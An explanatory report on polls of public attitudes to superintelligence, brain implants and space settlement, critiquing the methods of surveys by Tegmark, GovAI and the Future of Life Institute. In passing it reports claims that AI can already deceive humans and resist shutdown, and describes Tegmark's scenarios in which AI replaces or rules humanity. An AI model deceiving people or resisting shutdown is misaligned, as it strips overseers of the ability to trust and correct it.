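# Public opinion on superintelligence, human enhancement and settling space

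## The futures technologists propose and what a poll can measure

Pollsters and academics survey the public about superintelligence, human enhancement and space settlement, which some technologists are already working towards. Technologists here are the founders, executives, investors and researchers who build advanced AI, brain implants or rockets. Some hope for machines that outthink people, some for people with altered bodies and minds, some for cities off the Earth, and a few for all three. Most of the surveys are American, and groups with a stake in the results paid for many of them.

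### Three proposed futures

Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Pollsters have no standard wording for it, so they each describe it to respondents differently. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is less capable. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes AGI as AI that matches human performance on all tasks, and superintelligence as AI that goes far beyond it. As of December 2026, the strongest AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. More than a billion people use AI, but the methods for aligning and monitoring it are still imperfect.

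The leading AI companies say openly that they are aiming for superintelligence. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and its goal is to put "truly general AI" into as many hands as possible. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2025 that the company was starting to aim beyond AGI, for superintelligence. "We love our current products, but we are here for the glorious future," he added, in a passage that Time quoted. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, dated 10 August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg promised everyone a personal superintelligent agent that would work around the clock on their health, career, finances and hobbies. He expects its main use to be invention, and he expects employment to rise over time.

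These people disagree. Zuckerberg wrote that he cannot understand why anyone who believes AI will eliminate most jobs would rush to build it. He also rejects the idea of one benevolent superintelligence, because people's values conflict and a single system would have to favour some of them. TechRadar reported that Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have denied that automating everything is their goal. Suleyman, who wrote as head of Microsoft's superintelligence team, rejects the idea of an "unbounded and unlimited entity". He would build systems for particular fields such as medicine and clean energy, with limits on their autonomy, because he has met nobody with a reassuring answer to how people would contain something that keeps getting smarter than they are. In 2023, Vox quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, asking how much permission developers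 need from society before they change it irrevocably. None of these men, in these statements, defends successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity.

Suleyman ends by calling his limited version the superintelligence "I believe the world wants". He cites no survey to support this claim about public opinion.

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond present human limits of body, mind and lifespan. Bell and Taillandier, in *Cosmos-Politanism*, trace its modern form to British scientists of the 1920s. One of them, the crystallographer J. D. Bernal, imagined people spending their first 60 to 120 years unmodified, in dancing, poetry and lovemaking, before having new senses and limbs grafted onto them. He also imagined these post-humans eventually colonising the solar system, so transhumanism was linked to settling space from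 early on. Bell and Taillandier count Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and the investor Peter Thiel among the billionaires who now promote such projects. They also report unprecedented funding for anti-ageing therapies and for work on mind uploading, which would copy a person's mind into a computer but is not yet possible.

Brain implants already exist, and Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 to make them. He gives his reasoning in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, from August 2024. He estimates that a person communicates less than one bit per second averaged over a whole day, whereas a machine could manage terabits, so talking to a human would be "like talking to a tree" for the machine. His long-term aim is therefore a faster connection between brain and AI, which he calls symbiosis. Patients come first, because surgeons cannot eliminate the risk and a paralysed person has the most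 to gain. Healthy people could follow once thousands of patients have used the device for years with minimal risk. But Musk also wants those patients to communicate faster than any healthy person can, so his plan includes enhancement, meaning abilities beyond the normal, even before healthy people receive implants. Neuralink's president, DJ Seo, hopes to implant an "otherwise healthy" person by 2030, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Neuralink 'Jesus-Level Technology'*. In January 2026 the company had 21 people in its trials.

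Space exploration means sending probes or crews, while settlement means people living permanently off Earth. Musk wants settlement. In *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for prospective investors, his rocket company SpaceX describes its mission as making life multiplanetary, extending "the light of consciousness to the stars", and ultimately building cities on other planets. The argument is that a single catastrophe we can't predict or control could destroy a civilisation on one planet, so a second home would be a backup for the species. Condon (2026) reports in *‘We do not want humans to have the same fate as dinosaurs’* that Musk receives part of his pay only if Mars has a permanent colony of at least one million people. In *The Mars Delusion*, Wismayer (2026) quotes Musk's 2024 prediction that people would land there in under ten years and that there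 would be a city "for sure" in thirty.

Bezos, who founded Amazon and the rocket company Blue Origin, has a different reason. He told an Italian audience in October 2025 that millions of people would be living in space within a couple of decades, mostly "because they want to", and that robots could do any necessary work on the Moon more cheaply. Royle (2025), in *Amazon founder Jeff Bezos says ‘millions of people’ will be living in space by 2045*, contrasts this with the view of Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft: "Space? We have a lot to do here on Earth." Fortune (2023) reported that Bezos hopes for a trillion humans in the solar system over hundreds or thousands of years, with a thousand Mozarts and a thousand Einsteins alive at any time.

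### For myself, for others, for humanity

If nine in ten people said in a poll that they would not move to space, Bezos's forecast could still come true. It requires only a few million willing settlers, less than a tenth of one percent of humanity. The poll also wouldn't show whether the people who refused would try to stop the others from going, or whether they like the idea of humanity living on several worlds while they stay on Earth.

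Polls often mix together three separate questions: what people want for themselves, what they would allow others to do, and what they want for humanity.

A person's answers about brain implants can differ widely depending on whether the question is about herself, other adults or society. A healthy woman of forty might not want an implant because she sees no reason to let a robot sew electrodes into her brain. She might still let other adults have one, since she thinks what they do with their own heads is their business. That would include healthy adults as well as people like Noland Arbaugh, the paralysed man who in January 2024 became the first person to receive a Neuralink device and who, according to Vance in *The Merge*, loved the idea of becoming a cyborg. Yet she might be sorry to see most people have implants, because she expects that employers would then require them and she would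 lose a job for refusing.

Her position is consistent. Her worry follows from what Musk told the Lex Fridman Podcast, that people with the device could communicate much faster, but only with others who have one, because anyone else could not absorb the signals quickly enough. Each new user makes life a little harder for people without the device, so what looks like a private choice affects others once a hundred million people make it. An ambitious man could just as well want an implant for himself and hope that hardly anyone else gets one, since the advantage lies in being ahead.

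So a headline such as "most people reject brain chips" could be based on any of the three answers. The result could also depend on what the chip is for, since the same woman might accept one immediately if she lost the use of her hands.

These questions are harder to separate for superintelligence. People can decline the personal agent that Zuckerberg offers, but they can't opt out of living in a world where others have such agents, or where a company has built something it cannot control. What people want for themselves therefore depends heavily on what happens to everyone, and the most politically important question is what they would allow others to build.

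### Samples and margins of error

A typical national poll surveys one or two thousand of the more than 250 million US adults. Whether those respondents represent the whole adult population depends on how the pollster recruited them.

For a probability sample, the pollster picks people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as a register of postal addresses. Everyone on the list has a known chance of selection, so a statistician can calculate how far the sample is likely to differ from the population. This method is slow and expensive, and many of the people selected never reply. A cheaper method is to use an opt-in panel of volunteers who have signed up with a survey company, usually online and for small rewards. Nobody knows what chance a given adult had of being in such a panel, and people who never volunteer for surveys had no chance.

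Pollsters of both kinds then weight the answers, so that groups with too few respondents count for more and groups with too many count for less. If people over 65 make up 20% of adults but 30% of a sample, each older respondent counts as 20/30, or about 0.67 of a person, and each younger one as 80/70, or about 1.14. A proposal favoured by 40% of the older group and 60% of the younger group would then have 54% support in the raw result and 56% after weighting. Weighting corrects imbalances only in the traits the pollster measured, typically age, sex, race, education and region. If people who join online panels are keener on technology than others of the same age and schooling, a poll can still misstate public opinion on superintelligence even when every weight is correct.

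The margin of error describes the luck of the draw in a random sample. For the usual 95% level of confidence the formula is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

where p is the share giving an answer and n the number of respondents. The figure 1.96 comes from the bell curve, 95% of which lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the middle. Take 2,000 respondents who split evenly, so that p = 0.5. Then p(1−p) is 0.25, dividing by 2,000 gives 0.000125, the square root of that is about 0.0112, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points. If the pollster drew such samples over and over, about 95 in 100 would land within 2.2 points of the truth.

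Because n is under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many people. Estimates for small groups within a poll are much less precise than those for the whole sample. The margin for 200 respondents is 6.9 points, so a five-point gap between, say, young men and everyone else may be due to chance. Weighting usually widens the margin too. If weighting makes results from 2,000 respondents only as precise as those from 1,333, the margin is 2.7 points. The formula isn't strictly justified for an opt-in panel, because the sample isn't random, but companies often print a margin anyway.

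### What the margin leaves out

All of this concerns who answers. The formula contains nothing about the question.

A wording effect is a change in answers caused by how a question is phrased. In an American experiment that Donald Rugg published in 1941, interviewers asked one group whether the country should forbid public speeches against democracy and another whether it should allow them. Among those with an opinion, 54% of the first group would forbid the speeches, while 75% of the second would not allow them. The two answers are logically equivalent, yet they differ by 21 points, far more than an ordinary margin of error. Answers about superintelligence could likewise depend on whether a pollster asks about "banning" it or "not allowing" it.

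Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with whatever statement the pollster offers. To detect it, a researcher can put a statement to half the sample and its opposite to the other half. If 60% of the first half agree that humanity should settle Mars, and 60% of the second half agree that it should not, then about a fifth of people would agree with either statement.

A non-attitude is an answer that someone makes up on the spot, with no prior view. In the late 1970s, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third offered an opinion on it. Superintelligence and Martian cities are real proposals, but many respondents will have barely thought about them. Their answers are sincere enough, but may change within a week, and an introductory sentence about cures for cancer or about extinction can change them a lot.

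A poll's sponsor also decides what to ask. In September 2023 the AI Policy Institute, an American think tank, paid the survey company YouGov to question 1,118 Americans, and 63% said that regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence. The formula gives a margin of error of 2.8 points, so sampling chance is a poor explanation for the majority, though YouGov uses an opt-in panel. But the institute had a position. Its director, Daniel Colson, told Vox that letting technologists set the direction of society was "extremely undemocratic". Vox summed up the result as Americans not wanting superintelligence, but the question was about what regulation should allow others to do. A person could answer yes and still hope that somebody builds a safe version later.

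The institute also tested the argument that America must build powerful AI before China does. In one version, 67% favoured restricting how powerful AI models can become, even at the risk of American companies falling behind China, and 14% disagreed. That wording does mention a drawback of restriction, but a sponsor who wanted the opposite result could have named a different one, such as medicines arriving years late. A majority rejected the China argument in all five wordings the institute tried, so a single loaded phrase is unlikely to have produced the result, although the same sponsor commissioned all five.

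## Two early surveys: readers of Life 3.0 and the American public in 2018

In August 2017, six years before the AI Policy Institute's polls, the physicist Max Tegmark published *Life 3.0*, a book about what AI might do to human life. Tegmark is a professor at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. He invited people to say on the institute's website what sort of future they wanted, in a survey that covered a far wider set of questions than the later polls. In June 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe of the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI) at Oxford surveyed 2,000 American adults about AI, including machines that could do nearly everyone's job. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so people answered both surveys years before most of the public had talked with an AI model.

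### What Tegmark asked

Tegmark (2017), in *Superintelligence survey*, first asked when, if ever, AI would outperform humans at all intellectual tasks, and whether that would be a good thing. He then asked whether people wanted superintelligence, which he defined as "general intelligence far beyond human level". He introduced this question with two sentences. In the first, he suggested that intelligence produced everything we love about civilisation, so adding machine intelligence could make it even better. In the second, he mentioned the worry that such machines would end up controlling us, with goals that might not match ours. This introduction was fairly balanced, but people who had never thought about the subject read both arguments just before answering.

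Pollsters still seldom ask the rest of Tegmark's questions. He asked who should be in control if superintelligence arrives, and what a future civilisation should strive for. He also asked whether people would want their own AI helper to be conscious or would prefer a "zombie" that could only pretend. This question concerns sentient AI, which has experiences of its own, such as pleasure or pain. Another question was whether people wanted life to spread into the cosmos. This goes well beyond Musk's city on Mars, to cosmic expansion, in which humans or their machines spread to other stars over very long times. Because the question said "life" rather than "people", a respondent who said yes could have been picturing families on starships or a galaxy full of machines.

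### The 12 scenarios

Respondents also picked a favourite among 12 futures from the book. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises each future in a sentence or two.

In five of them, superintelligence exists and people live alongside it, mostly in comfort. In Libertarian Utopia, property rights keep the peace between humans, superintelligences, uploaded minds and cyborgs (humans with machine parts joined to the body or brain). In Benevolent Dictator, an AI runs society by strict rules, and most people are glad of it. The Protector God also looks after human happiness, but it hides so well that many people doubt it exists. The Gatekeeper stops anyone from building a second superintelligence and otherwise does as little as it can, but it permanently halts technological progress. In Enslaved God, humans confine the AI and use it to produce enormous wealth, with good or bad results depending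 on who controls it.

In Conquerors, AI gets rid of humans by a method we don't understand, and in Zookeeper it keeps a few of us alive in misery. In Descendants, AIs replace humanity but allow it a graceful exit, so that the last people feel about them as parents feel about a brilliant child. This is a gentle form of successionism, and Tegmark was unusual in including it as a survey option.

The other four futures contain no superintelligence. In Egalitarian Utopia, humans, cyborgs and uploads live together without private property and with a guaranteed income. In 1984, a human surveillance state bans certain kinds of AI research. In Reversion, society returns to a pre-technological life in the style of the Amish. In Self-destruction, humanity wipes itself out, perhaps with nuclear weapons or an engineered disease.

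The list works better as a book chapter than as a survey question because each scenario combines several things. A person who preferred Egalitarian Utopia to Libertarian Utopia might dislike private property or superintelligence, and her choice would not show which. The names are not neutral, and few people will choose a scenario called 1984. A person who wanted the law to hold back superintelligence while medicine and everything else carried on had no obvious option. A ban came with either a police state or a return to pre-industrial technology, and Egalitarian Utopia meant giving up private property.

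### Why 14,866 answers are not enough

Tegmark's results page covers the first 14,866 people to take the survey. The institute published their answers as charts, and neither the translated versions nor the press coverage of the book seems to give the percentages. The useful part of the survey is therefore its questions. Even with the percentages, readers could have learned little about the public because of how people came to take part.

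The institute invited people to take the survey in its own newsletter, *FLI August, 2017 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2017), alongside podcasts, radio interviews and reviews of the book. Just below the invitation was an extract in which Tegmark warned that if a superintelligent AI's goals are not aligned with ours, "we're in trouble". The Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018) reported that the survey had drawn over 50,000 people by the end of the year, and noted high engagement "from our readers". So the respondents were largely people who already followed the institute or had heard Tegmark talk about his book, and who chose to fill in a questionnaire about superintelligence.

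A margin of error is meaningless for a sample of volunteers, even though the formula would give only 0.8 points for 14,866 people and 0.4 for 50,000.

Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of adults want superintelligence and that they are three times as likely as other adults to take the survey. Out of every 1,000 adults, 400 want it and 600 do not. If 3% of the 400 and 1% of the 600 take part, the survey collects 12 answers in favour and 6 against, which is 67% support. A million respondents recruited in the same way would also give 67%, with a tiny margin of error, even though the true figure is 40%.

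Weighting could not correct the result, because Tegmark's summary doesn't give the respondents' ages, sexes or countries, or how interested they already were in superintelligence. The direction of the error is also unclear, since some of the institute's followers find the subject thrilling and others find it frightening.

A much smaller poll had the same flaw, which is that its respondents chose to take part. IEET (2012), a think tank sympathetic to transhumanism, reported that 63.43% of its readers wanted to live for eternity, while 17.59% would settle for a normal 80 to 100 years. Its percentages fit a total of 216 respondents exactly. The poll doesn't show that most of humanity wants immortality, and IEET's own headline attributed the wish only to its readers. Tegmark had about 70 times as many respondents, but they had volunteered in much the same way.

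### The Oxford survey of June 2018

Zhang and Dafoe hired YouGov to survey the American public for *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), and the survey ran from 6 to 14 June 2018. According to *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a catalogue of such polls by the research group AI Impacts, YouGov collected 2,387 responses and matched them down to 2,000, keeping the set of people who together most resembled the adult population. YouGov's panel members are also volunteers, but they joined to answer questions on many subjects, not because of an interest in AI.

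Zhang and Dafoe also preregistered their analysis, filing a plan in a public archive in advance. This makes it harder for researchers to search the data for a striking pattern and then pretend they had been looking for it all along. The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund and Good Ventures, a foundation that also funds work on the dangers of advanced AI, funded the survey. The sponsors had an interest in the subject, but Zhang and Dafoe published the questionnaire with its results, so readers can check the wording.

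The 2018 survey asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when machines can do "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today better than the median human". It told respondents to ignore jobs that law or custom reserves for people, such as serving on a jury. This definition sets a much lower bar than superintelligence. Read literally, it requires a machine to perform surgery better than the median person, who has no surgical training. *High-level machine intelligence*, the GovAI chapter that reports these results, equates the definition with what many people would call human-level AI.

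Support for developing it stood at 31% and opposition at 27%, while 29% neither supported nor opposed it and 12% did not know. The margin of error on the gap between two answers to the same question is wider than the margin on either answer alone. Here it is about 3.3 points before allowing for weighting, so a four-point lead is close to a tie. The 41% who took no side were a larger group than either the supporters or the opponents.

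Americans were warmer towards AI in general than towards high-level machine intelligence, with 41% in favour of developing AI and 22% against. Some of this difference may come from how the survey described them. Before asking about AI in general, Zhang and Dafoe showed each person five uses for it, drawn from a list that included diagnosing skin cancer and blocking spam. For high-level machine intelligence, they gave only a definition, in which machines outdo people at almost all paid work.

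However, more respondents expected high-level machine intelligence to be bad for humanity in the long run than expected it to be good. In total, 5% expected it to be extremely good, 21% good on balance, 22% bad on balance and 12% extremely bad. Another 21% chose the neutral answer and 18% did not know. The "extremely bad" option mentioned possible human extinction, but people who feared a catastrophe with survivors could also have chosen it, so the 12% who did may not all have expected extinction.

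Since 34% expected harm but only 27% were opposed, at least 7% of Americans must have expected the technology to do harm without opposing its development. They may have thought it was coming regardless, or that they had no right to stop it, but Zhang and Dafoe did not ask about this. Many people did think it was coming soon. The median respondent put the chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2028 at 54%, while AI researchers at the time expected it much later.

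### How firm these opinions were

Many respondents had only a vague idea of what AI is. Zhang and Dafoe asked roughly a quarter of them to pick out technologies that use it. About 64% picked social robots, but only 36% picked Google Search and 28% picked film and book recommendations, which most of them probably used every week. People with such a vague idea of AI probably didn't have settled views on machines that could do almost every job.

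The answers also depended heavily on how pollsters asked. In GovAI's survey, whose text is reproduced in its *Topline questionnaire*, each person first rated five global risks from a list of 15. Of the 573 who rated the harmful consequences of AI, 35% thought the damage would be severe or catastrophic, the lowest share for any risk on the list. For weapons of mass destruction, the share was 69%. Yet a year earlier, in a Morning Consult poll that AI Impacts also catalogued, 50% of Americans agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat and 31% disagreed. Opinion is unlikely to have moved that far in a year. Morning Consult asked people whether they agreed with a statement, which encourages them to say yes, whereas Zhang and Dafoe had people rate AI on the same scale as nuclear weapons and water shortages.

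### Men, the rich and graduates

Gaps in support between groups were larger than the overall gap between supporters and opponents. Among men, 39% supported developing high-level machine intelligence, compared with 25% of women. Support was 47% in households with incomes above $100,000 and 24% in those below $30,000. It was 45% among people with computer science or programming experience and 23% among those without. These gaps remained after Zhang and Dafoe accounted for the groups' other traits. No group they examined had majority support.

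The result for women contradicts the claim that worry about advanced AI is mainly a male concern, which Zhang and Dafoe had found in two writers. The psychologist Steven Pinker had explained it with evolutionary psychology, while the scholar Kate Crawford had attributed it to privilege, since the men in question did not have to face the harms AI was already causing, such as biased algorithms.

College graduates were more likely to favour AI in general (57%) than people with no more than a high school education (29%). But GovAI found that among people equally keen on AI in general, those with a four-year degree were more likely to oppose high-level machine intelligence. Zhang and Dafoe suspected that people whose jobs are easiest to automate are the least enthusiastic about AI. If so, graduates may be more opposed to high-level machine intelligence because it would do almost all economically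 relevant work, including theirs. This is a guess, and Zhang and Dafoe left the puzzle to later research.

### Good questions and a good sample

Zhang and Dafoe's results indicate that in the summer of 2018 Americans were split on building human-level AI and leaned towards expecting harm from it, and that many had no opinion. Tegmark's survey can't support conclusions about the whole country because its respondents were volunteers, but it can show that a view exists. If a few hundred of them chose Descendants, then some people do welcome the replacement of humanity, but the survey can't tell us how many in the wider population agree.

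On the other hand, Zhang and Dafoe did not ask Tegmark's more interesting questions, such as who should control superintelligence and whether it should fill the galaxy. A man who told YouGov that he somewhat supported high-level machine intelligence might have been hoping for cheaper goods and a shorter working week. We can't tell from his answer whether superintelligence would have horrified or delighted him.

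The obvious remedy was to ask a sample like Zhang and Dafoe's the kind of question Tegmark had asked. Tegmark's Future of Life Institute did this for superintelligence in autumn 2025, when it surveyed 2,000 American adults for *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). A year later, other American pollsters were asking whether to pause or ban superintelligence.

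## The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey of 2,000 Americans

The Future of Life Institute commissioned Bryson Gillette, an American communications firm, to survey 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The institute described this as, to its knowledge, the first large public survey of American attitudes to developing AGI and superintelligence. That slightly overstates its novelty, because Zhang and Dafoe had asked as many people about human-level AI in 2018 and the AI Policy Institute had asked about superintelligence in 2023. But Bryson Gillette also asked whether ending death or colonising space was a good reason to build such a machine, which neither earlier survey had done.

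Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes its method in only a few lines. The firm reached people by text message and through a panel, had them answer online, and weighted the results to match the national population. It says every respondent was randomly selected, but doesn't say whether the panel was opt-in. If it was, the claim can't be right, because members of opt-in panels come from sources such as banner ads and social media, according to Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results, especially for young people*.

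Bryson Gillette's margin of error, 2.2 points, is what the simple formula gives for 2,000 people, so it doesn't account for weighting. The institute was more careful in a later poll of 1,004 likely voters, reported in its *New Poll* (2026), where it stated a margin of 4.7 points rather than the formula's 3.1. Weighting as heavy as that would raise the firm's margin to about 3.3 points. None of the main results below depends on a gap that small.

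### What respondents read first

Before rating benefits or risks, respondents read a description of expert-level AI as systems that pursue complex goals on their own and match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. The seven examples included running a scientific project from start to finish, diagnosing illness as well as a specialist doctor, and carrying out a company's business plan over several years.

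They also read about superhuman AI, meaning systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". This is close to the usual meaning of superintelligence. Such systems might invent new technologies, outmanoeuvre human organisations in business or war, and design even better AI.

Both descriptions ended with a statement that people disagree about whether to develop the technology. Proponents of expert-level AI were said to expect "many benefits" and critics "significant risks", while for superhuman AI the wording was "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks". This is fairly even-handed for a survey whose sponsor campaigns against superintelligence. The wording favored the institute's position in one sentence, where respondents read that many AI researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, because the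 systems could speed up their own improvement. That sentence doesn't seem to have persuaded many people, since Bryson Gillette found that few expected expert-level AI to lead quickly to superhuman AI.

### Ending death, colonising space

The firm then listed possible benefits and asked whether each was a good or bad reason to develop the technology. For expert-level AI, most respondents said good reasons included curing diseases (83%), education and healthcare for everyone regardless of place or income (75%), and faster economic growth (70%). The ratings for superhuman AI were lower.

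| Possible benefit of superhuman AI | Good reason to develop it | Bad reason to develop it |
|---|---|---|
| Solving all major scientific challenges | 67% | 14% |
| Creating abundance and eliminating scarcity | 66% | 13% |
| Competing with other countries | 59% | 19% |
| Ending disease, ageing and death | 58% | 22% |
| Enabling space exploration and colonisation | 56% | 19% |
| Expanding human capabilities and consciousness | 53% | 23% |

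The rest said the reason was neither good nor bad, or weren't sure. The bottom three benefits are the ones that transhumanists and people who want to settle space care about most. A majority still called each of these a good reason, outnumbering those who called it a bad one by at least 30 percentage points.

Many Americans seem to want AI to cure diseases but are less sure about wanting it to end ageing and death. Curing diseases scored 83% as a reason to build expert-level AI, while ending disease, ageing and death scored 58% as a reason to build superhuman AI. Part of that 25-point drop could come from the type of AI, since superhuman AI is more frightening. But competing with other countries, a benefit included in both lists, scored 60% for expert-level AI and 59% for superhuman AI, so most of the drop probably came from adding ageing and death to disease. Among people who did best on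 a test of AI knowledge, the drop was larger, from 91% to 55%.

These figures show what people consider good reasons to build superhuman AI, not how many want to live forever or move to Mars. Someone who wants to settle Mars could still call space a poor reason to build it, because they think rockets will get us there without it. Some of the answer options are also too broad. A person who likes telescopes and probes but sees no point in a colony had to give one answer for both, and "consciousness" could mean many things. Pollsters who ask about space directly have learned more about who would go and who people think should pay.

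Respondents could also see a good reason to develop superhuman AI and still oppose it because they thought other reasons outweighed that one. At least 33% saw good reasons on both sides, since 67% thought solving scientific challenges was a good reason to develop it and 66% thought human extinction was a good reason not to.

### The risks, and a confusing question

Extinction and AI becoming impossible to control were each rated a good reason not to develop superhuman AI by 66% of respondents. The figure was 65% each for replacing human decision-making and concentrating power in whoever creates the technology, 64% for systems improving beyond human intervention, and 61% for the transformation of human society and values. These figures are all within five points of each other, so their order means little, though the institute's summary emphasizes it. For expert-level AI, the figures ranged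 from 59% to 64%.

On average, the benefits of expert-level AI scored 68% and its risks 62%. For superhuman AI, the benefits fell to 60% and the risks rose slightly to just under 65%. The appeal of the benefits therefore fell more than alarm about the risks rose.

Some respondents seem to have misunderstood the question about reasons not to develop superhuman AI. About 23% said that the potential extinction of humanity was a *bad* reason not to develop it. Some may have meant that extinction is too far-fetched to worry about. Others may have overlooked the word "not". The scale ran from "very good reason not to develop" to "very bad", and a person in a hurry who thinks extinction would be very bad could easily tick "very bad". If so, the ratings understate how seriously people take the risks. Because this error would weaken the institute's case, the sponsor's bias is an unlikely explanation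 for it.

### Never, not yet, or as fast as possible

The firm also asked how each kind of AI should be developed. For superhuman AI, 30% said nobody should ever develop it, and another 34% would allow it only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Bryson Gillette described these 64% as "not bought in". It classed 16% as ambiguous and another 16% as "bought in", which included people who would leave development to normal business processes and the 5% who wanted it as quickly as possible. The remaining roughly 4% were most likely unsure.

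For expert-level AI, 17% chose never and 40% chose only once safe, which the institute totals as 57%. For superhuman AI, the share choosing never was nearly twice as high, but the total was only seven points higher, at 64%. Around 12% of adults rejected superhuman AI under current conditions but not expert-level AI. Bryson Gillette's summary understates support for expert-level AI, describing the bought-in group as just under one in ten when its detailed results give 17%.

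The 64% all oppose building superhuman AI now, but they differ about the future. The 34% would presumably drop their objection if somebody showed convincingly that such a system was safe. Together with the ambiguous and bought-in groups, they make up 66% of adults. A newspaper could therefore truthfully report either that about two-thirds of Americans oppose superhuman AI until it is safe, or that about two-thirds would accept it under some conditions.

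In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, only 27% opposed developing high-level machine intelligence. But they asked about a less powerful machine, and their answer scale ran from support to opposition, with no separate option for waiting until it was safe. The two surveys therefore don't show that opposition more than doubled in seven years.

Two-thirds of respondents expected someone to develop superhuman AI, while 23% expected technical obstacles or the government to prevent it. According to the institute, 49% thought it would arrive within five years. So at least some of those who answered "never" must have expected it to be developed anyway.

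### Do 95% of Americans oppose a race?

Tegmark said in the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence." He appears to have counted everyone except the 5% who chose "as quickly as possible."

That subtraction counts everyone else as agreeing with Tegmark, including the 16% whom Bryson Gillette itself called ambiguous, the few who had no answer, and the roughly 11% who were happy to leave superhuman AI to normal business processes. The institute says the leading AI companies are racing to build such systems as a matter of ordinary business, so by its own account those 11% were content with the race. By the same arithmetic, 70% of Americans don't want a permanent ban, because only 30% chose "never". Tegmark would rightly object that many of the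 70% want a ban for now.

The institute also equated the 5% with support for "the status quo of fast, unregulated development". But respondents could reasonably have thought that "normal business processes" described the status quo better, in which case support for the status quo was 16%. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, summarised the poll as 64% against 5%, which leaves out 31% of the sample.

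More people choose speed when pollsters offer only two options. Axios' *Americans to business* (May 2025) reported that 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, while 23% wanted them to go quickly and accept mistakes. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, described a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Those polls were about AI in general, and some people who want chatbots developed quickly would oppose superintelligence. Still, around a fifth of Americans choose speed when the alternative is caution, and a 5% share for the most extreme of several options is not evidence against that.

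Even so, more Americans favored caution than the race to superintelligence. The group that said never or not yet was four times the size of the bought-in group, and large majorities chose caution in both two-option polls. Tegmark's own survey would have supported him if he had said that nearly two-thirds of Americans don't want anyone to build superhuman AI until it is safe, if ever.

### Supporting everything

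Bryson Gillette also asked people whether they supported or opposed each of several approaches to developing advanced AI. Slow, heavily regulated development had 73% support and 12% opposition. Regulation like that for pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before release, had about as much support. Regulation like that for software came third, and an immediate pause until developers prove the technology safe had 64% support.

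A drug company has to test a pill for years before selling it, while a software company can release a program and fix it the next day. Yet software-style regulation outranked the pause, so at least 64% of respondents must have supported it, and at least 37% must have supported both it and heavy regulation. Some people may have read "like software" as meaning only more rules than now. A pause and heavy regulation are also compatible if one follows the other. But people who worked in AI or machine learning ranked heavy regulation first, and 52% of them supported *unrestricted* development, so at least a few must have supported both, even though the two policies contradict each other.

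This looks like acquiescence, and the firm's published results put an upper limit on how common it was. Among people with low scores on the knowledge test, 39% supported unrestricted development, and the share was no higher among those with moderate or high scores, so at most 39% of the whole sample supported it. Those supporters would include everyone who says yes to everything, which means such people make up at most 39% of respondents.

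In the worst case, 39 people in every 100 would be removed, all of them supporters of heavy regulation. That would leave 61 people, of whom 34 (56%) support it, so there would still be a majority for heavy regulation even under this very pessimistic assumption. The same calculation for the pause leaves 25 supporters out of 61, or 41%. The true figure is probably well above that, since some people who backed unrestricted development must have meant it, but the survey can't establish that most Americans with a considered view wanted an immediate pause.

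### People who know more about AI

Bryson Gillette's report describes a test in which respondents judged what AI can already do. High scorers made up 24% of the sample, moderate scorers 61% and low scorers 15%. For superhuman AI, 72% of high scorers chose "never" or "only once safe", compared with 49% of low scorers. With about 480 high scorers and 300 low scorers, the margin of error on that 23-point gap is around 7 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

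High scorers were more likely than low scorers to see abundance as a good reason to build superhuman AI (71% vs. 54%), and much more likely to see extinction as a good reason not to (79% vs. 48%). The institute concluded that people who understand AI better want tighter safeguards.

The test may have produced some of this pattern, though. Two of its correct answers were that AI can already deceive humans and that it can already act to prevent people from shutting it down. Just under half of respondents got the first right, and fewer got the second. Someone who knows little about AI but generally distrusts it would tend to guess both correctly and to oppose superhuman AI. High scorers were also older (47% were 55 or over), and older people were more likely to oppose superhuman AI anyway.

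People who described themselves as knowledgeable about AI were more likely to support unrestricted development. Among those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, 46% supported it, as did 39% of tech workers and 39% of people who used AI every day. The bought-in group for superhuman AI was 66% male, and 22% of its members worked in tech. Opponents were more likely than other adults to say they had no knowledge of AI or only a basic understanding, but they tended to do better on the test.

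One explanation is that people who build AI, or use it all day, see more of its benefits and may profit from it. They could know a lot about writing code with an AI model without having read about deceptive behaviour in safety tests. Another is that some respondents falsely claimed to be experts. The Pew Research Center warns that opt-in samples attract "bogus respondents", who rush through surveys for the reward without trying to answer truthfully, and that they cause the largest errors on rare attitudes and behaviours. Working in machine learning is rare, and somebody who ticks boxes at random could claim to do so, support two contradictory policies and fail the knowledge test.

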